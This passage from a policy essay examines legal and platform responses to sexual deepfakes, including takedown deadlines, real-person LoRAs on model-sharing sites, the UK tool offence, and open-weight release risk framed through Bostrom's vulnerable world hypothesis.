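Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove sexual images, real or fake, when the person in them reports that they didn't consent. The victim sends a signed request that identifies the image. The platform has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can take action against platforms that don't comply. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK has adopted the same deadline, while the EU has none.

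The duty gives victims a remedy that doesn't depend on identifying the offender. It is less useful against mass production like Grok's, which at its peak reached about 400,000 sexualised images of women every 48 hours. A victim must also find the image first, and the operators of a site that exists to publish deepfakes have little reason to comply.

There are no good figures yet on how often platforms meet the deadline. Before it applied, X often took longer than the deadline now allows. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, when the newest were a week old. After X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still view it. The sample is an imperfect test of how X handles complaints, because we don't know how many of the pictures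 anyone had reported.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2024 as *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

The experiment used only 50 pictures, all of invented people, but a result of 25 to nil is very unlikely to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that X could lose its safe harbor under American law if it ignored copyright notices, whereas complaints about nudity relied on X's own policy. Most victims can't use copyright, since it generally belongs to whoever took the photo. The new deadline should narrow the gap, and repeating the experiment would show whether it has.

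Critics such as Miers worry about false notices, and the Act's incentives give them reason to. A platform risks a penalty if it keeps an illegal image, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. A small platform with no lawyers may therefore decide that the safest policy is to delete everything that is reported. The Act also lacks two safeguards that American copyright law has: a way for the person who posted the material to object, and a penalty for knowingly making a false claim.

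One reply is that takedown notices for sexual images are easier to check than copyright claims. If somebody reports a critical news article as a sexual image, a moderator can see within seconds that the report is false. The difficult cases are pictures that do contain sex or nudity, such as commercial pornography whose performer consented, or a news photo that includes nudity. Leaving a deepfake up by mistake also does more damage than removing a lawful post by mistake, because a platform can restore the post but nobody can recall a deepfake that a whole school has saved. That is a good argument for removing images quickly, but it doesn't justify the missing safeguards. Congress could let people challenge removals and penalise deliberately false reports without giving platforms more time to act.

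## Open-weight models that anyone can copy and alter

Courts can seize a nudification site's address, and suppliers can stop serving the site, but neither step affects someone who makes sexual deepfakes with an open-weight model on their own computer. The model is a file that works without an account or an internet connection, so its developer can't ban the user, has no log of what the user made, and can't recall the copy.

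A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, close accounts, and fix a mistake for all its customers at once. When X tightened Grok's rules in January 2026, the number of sexualised pictures Grok posted fell within days. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, has no such control over downloaded copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the two most popular versions had 5 million downloads a month from one site alone. Many of these were probably repeat downloads, but there are far too many copies to track down.

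In the earlier model, p, the probability of punishment, is close to zero as long as the pictures stay on the user's computer. But c, the cost of the act, is somewhat higher than on a nudification site, because running a model at home takes a good graphics card and some technical skill. Closing the sites could therefore stop many casual users, even though the open models would remain.

### Who can still be punished?

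Laws against publishing sexual deepfakes apply no matter which tool made them. Bans on making them in private also apply to any tool, but they are hard to enforce.

Sanctions can also reach people who supply the models. Users often adapt an open-weight model and upload the new version for others, which makes the file and an account name public. The repository that hosts the file is usually run by a company, which can also be sanctioned. It can delete the file to stop further downloads from its site, but anyone who kept a copy can still share it.

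The original developer is easy to identify but controls the model only until release. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers of open models can't easily prevent deepfakes altogether, because users can train the models further. Fining a developer after release could therefore affect only its next model.

### Thirty-four thousand models of real people

A general image model may not be able to produce a likeness of a particular person. Users can change that with a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that steers the model towards one subject. Some creators needed only about 20 photos to make one, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Anyone who downloads the file can then make as many pictures of that person as they like.

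Hawkins and colleagues studied Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, the site hosted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an existing model. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a separate sample of 2,083 models of real people from Civitai and a larger repository, Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women.

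We can't tell how many of these models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and fewer than 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags.

Most of the models came from a small group of people, just as a few users once supplied most of the music on Gnutella. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a celebrity model, half had uploaded only one, while the rest had uploaded 96 per cent of the total, including one user who had uploaded 975. Banning a few hundred accounts could therefore have removed much of the supply.

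Money doesn't seem to have motivated most uploaders. Tips for all the celebrity models totaled about $1,500, or roughly 4 cents per model. Some people could earn more through bounties, rewards users offer for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most bounties on Civitai were for LoRAs, so buyers were often paying for a tool others could reuse.

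The repositories' rules also differed. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, including a model's sample pictures, but allowed models that could produce them. Models of real people made up 18 per cent of the sampled models on Civitai and 4 per cent of those on Hugging Face. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs.

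Civitai showed that it could keep some models off its site. It strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse images.

### What happened when payment companies objected

In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai changed its rules on content depicting real people. It first stopped users from earning money from this content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that customers would be unable to pay by card from 23 May.

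In the same month, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company blamed the payment companies and new laws. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, also from 404 Media, reports that a rival, Tensor.Art, then announced "temporary" restrictions on celebrity and pornographic models for the same reason. Payment companies had quickly changed the policies of two repositories without having to identify any uploaders.

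Copies of many of the models survived their deletion from Civitai. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, despite its stricter policy. That is about 15 per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, and Civitai had probably gained thousands more by the time of the ban. Other copies may have survived elsewhere. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites an article from another model-sharing site about where to find models deleted from Civitai.

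If users mainly saved the popular models, the ban may have protected little-known women more than film stars. The lawsuits against Kazaa users probably also protected obscure songs more than popular ones. But someone who wants to target a classmate can train a new model on her photos.

Some of the trade may have moved to the anonymous forum 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief spike in posts there about tools for making sexual deepfakes in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's ban. The researchers call this "possible displacement" because the delay makes the link to the ban uncertain.

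One 4chan user said that a skilled LoRA maker shared files only by torrent "because he is American". If that is true, fear of the law changed how he distributed his models but didn't stop him. Social disapproval probably wouldn't have stopped him either. Most people condemn sexual deepfakes, but the reactions these makers see every day are on the forum, where about 90 per cent of responses to shared LoRAs were positive.

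### Did fewer people share deepfakes?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of sexual deepfakes. The most useful indirect evidence comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The paper counts weekly posts on 4chan and two large pornography forums from November 2024 to September 2025, to see what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April and MrDeepfakes closed a week later.

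They used a synthetic control, which estimates what would otherwise have happened from a combination of untreated groups, in this case sections of the same forums devoted to other kinds of pornography. After the two events, people shared and requested more deepfakes on all three sites than the method predicted. Civitai's ban came less than a month after the House vote, so the results largely cover the period after the ban too. If these forums had depended on Civitai for new models, we'd expect sharing to have fallen by the summer, but it didn't.

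This doesn't show that the total number of deepfakes held steady. The researchers didn't follow individual users, so some people may have quit when MrDeepfakes closed while others posted more elsewhere. AI tools were also improving, which would increase deepfakes but not most other pornography, and the method would count that growth as an effect of the vote and the closure. On one forum, the increase began before either event.

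Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro go too far in concluding that, for many users of these sites, "awareness exists, but deterrence does not", because the criminal penalties took effect only in the fourth month before the data ended, and the first conviction came the following year. But the study shows that the news alone didn't produce a visible drop like the one in Swedish internet traffic on 1 April 2009.

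### Licences that nobody enforces

Developers can also set rules for using a model in its licence. Stable Diffusion's original 2022 licence forbids people to use it to harm minors or harass others, and requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to impose the same rules. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely", but Stability AI has no practical way to do that to a copy on someone's own computer.

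There seems to be no public case of a developer suing a user for breaking such a rule. The developer usually won't know about the breach and, because it isn't the victim, has little to gain from a lawsuit. Someone willing to commit a crime is unlikely to worry much about breaching a contract.

Licences might work better against repositories and businesses. A developer could ask a repository to remove an adapted model that breaks the licence, on the grounds that it violates copyright. In the experiment with fake nudes on X, copyright complaints got much faster results than complaints about nudity. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters, and the developer would still have to care enough to complain.

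### Britain's offence for the tool itself

The UK has gone further and made some models illegal to own. Images of child sexual abuse were already illegal there, including those made with AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence for tools "made or adapted" to create such images or help to create them. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a tool carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes programs, electronic information and online services, so it can cover a LoRA as well as a complete model.

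The ban on possession matters because a private user of an open-weight model may leave no other trace. Police who find a model adapted for this purpose on a computer don't need to prove that the owner made any images with it, though they still need a reason to search the computer. The law protects people who had no cause to suspect what the file was, or who received it without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

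According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the offence is aimed partly at models that people have optimised to produce abuse images. Someone who adapted an ordinary image model for abuse would therefore be liable, but the model's original developer usually would not. A repository is also not liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it finds out. This gives repositories a reason to act on reports, but less reason to search for abusive models themselves.

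The offence is too new to have a measurable effect. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) became law on 29 April 2026, but the version online in late August still marked section 72 as not yet in force. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures count the images analysts found rather than all the images people made, so they will be an imperfect baseline for judging the law.

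The same Act creates a separate offence for tools that make fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on it in October.

The British government has also planned a measure that would let developers test whether their models produce child abuse images, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Developers couldn't legally run such tests because creating the images is a crime. Testing before release is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct the copies afterwards.

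### When one success is too many

Halving the number of sexual deepfakes would be worthwhile, but a partial reduction may not be enough where a single success could be a catastrophe, for example if a future open-weight model helped somebody build a biological weapon.

Suppose 10,000 people would each try to cause such a disaster, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. We'd expect 10 disasters. If sanctions deter 90 per cent of these people, we'd expect only one, but the chance of at least one is still 63 per cent. That chance is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where n is the number of people who try and s is each one's chance of success.

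| People who still try | Each one's chance of success | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Deterring 90 per cent of people is still very valuable. If ten disasters were otherwise expected, each killing 1,000 people, it would save 9,000 lives on average. The chance of at least one disaster matters most only when the first would be so bad that later ones hardly matter.

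These figures hold only if sanctions deter capable and incapable people equally. But the people who give up may be the least committed and the least likely to succeed. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 people each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the other 1,000 each have a 1 in 182 chance. The expected number of disasters is still about 10. If sanctions deter all of the first group and none of the second, we'd still expect about 5.5 disasters, and at least one is almost certain.

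### Bostrom's argument about people who can't be deterred

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that no sanction will deter everyone. Some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and he calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. In the earlier model, their expected benefit, b, exceeds any punishment a court could impose. If one person in ten million were like this, there would be about 800 of them in the world.

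Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. It could confiscate the materials, but people would hide some. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, even though the idea horrified nearly everyone else.

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, one success would be enough to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years in that case, unless governments became far better at stopping people before they acted.

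His general hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present levels of policing and international cooperation. By devastation he means, for example, the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The argument concerns technology in general and does not show that any existing open-weight model is this dangerous. It does show why evidence from music piracy would be of limited use if one were. A copyright law that reduces internet traffic by 16 per cent is a success, but the same percentage fall in the number of people trying to release a pathogen would barely change the chance that somebody releases one.

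### Skill, materials and detection

The main practical objection is that someone who wants to cause a disaster needs more than a capable AI model. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither killed large numbers of people with them, despite having more money and followers than a lone attacker would.

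The chances of overcoming each of these obstacles multiply. Suppose an attacker has to work out a method, get the materials, make the weapon and release it, with a 1 in 10 chance of managing each step. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model made the first step certain but didn't help with the others, the chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. Almost every attempt would still fail, but with 1,000 people trying, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 9.5 to 63 per cent, as in the table.

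Running a model at home is also almost impossible to detect, though police are more likely to notice someone buying unusual materials or recruiting helpers. If police have a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a plot, they will discover 46 per cent of plots that last a year. If a model cut the work to three months, they would discover only 14 per cent, even if they were just as vigilant.

Governments can strengthen these obstacles without controlling every copy of a model. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA-making machine. He thinks such measures give only partial protection, and that defending against every easily made weapon of mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

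Monitoring everyone would also be dangerous, because a government could use the system against its critics. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's argument is therefore a stronger reason to protect particular materials and to be careful about particular models than to monitor everybody.

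### Should developers release their models?

Supporters of open release point out that most users do nothing harmful. Users can keep private data on their own computers, adapt a model to a language or task that its developer ignored, and go on using it if the company raises its prices or closes. Outside researchers can examine how the model works. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues studied, 7 per cent of Stable Diffusion variants targeted real people and 4 per cent were openly sexual, so a ban on all variants would mostly affect other uses.

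The main argument for limiting release is that it is irreversible. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still release it next year if it proves safe, but it can't take the model back after releasing it. Waiting also does some harm, because people go without a useful tool in the meantime, but that harm is usually easier to reverse than a serious mistake about safety.

Many supporters of open release argue that only the added risk should count, meaning the harm a new model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. This is the right comparison for a single release decision. If a hundred nudification sites already make convincing fakes for a few cents, withholding another model of the same quality would protect very few people. The benefits should be counted the same way, because a model that can do little more than existing ones also adds little benefit.

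Releasing a new model can add significant risk even when similar tools exist. Stable Diffusion was already widely available when the developer Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image model, in August 2024. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai then jumped, and by December 44 per cent of new Flux LoRAs there were designed to depict real people. The number of such models was already growing, so Flux's release doesn't explain all of them, but it probably made the problem worse.

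Small increases can also add up. If each of 20 successive models makes misuse 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the one before, misuse ends up almost seven times as likely to succeed as it was before the first model. Every developer could correctly say that its model had added little. A regulator would therefore have to look at the total increase as well as at each release.

The added risk of a model can also grow after its release. A new image model may add little risk while nudification sites are easy to find, but if police later close most of those sites, people who want to make deepfakes will turn to models they can still download. A developer who counts only the risk on release day assumes that enforcement against the other tools will never improve.
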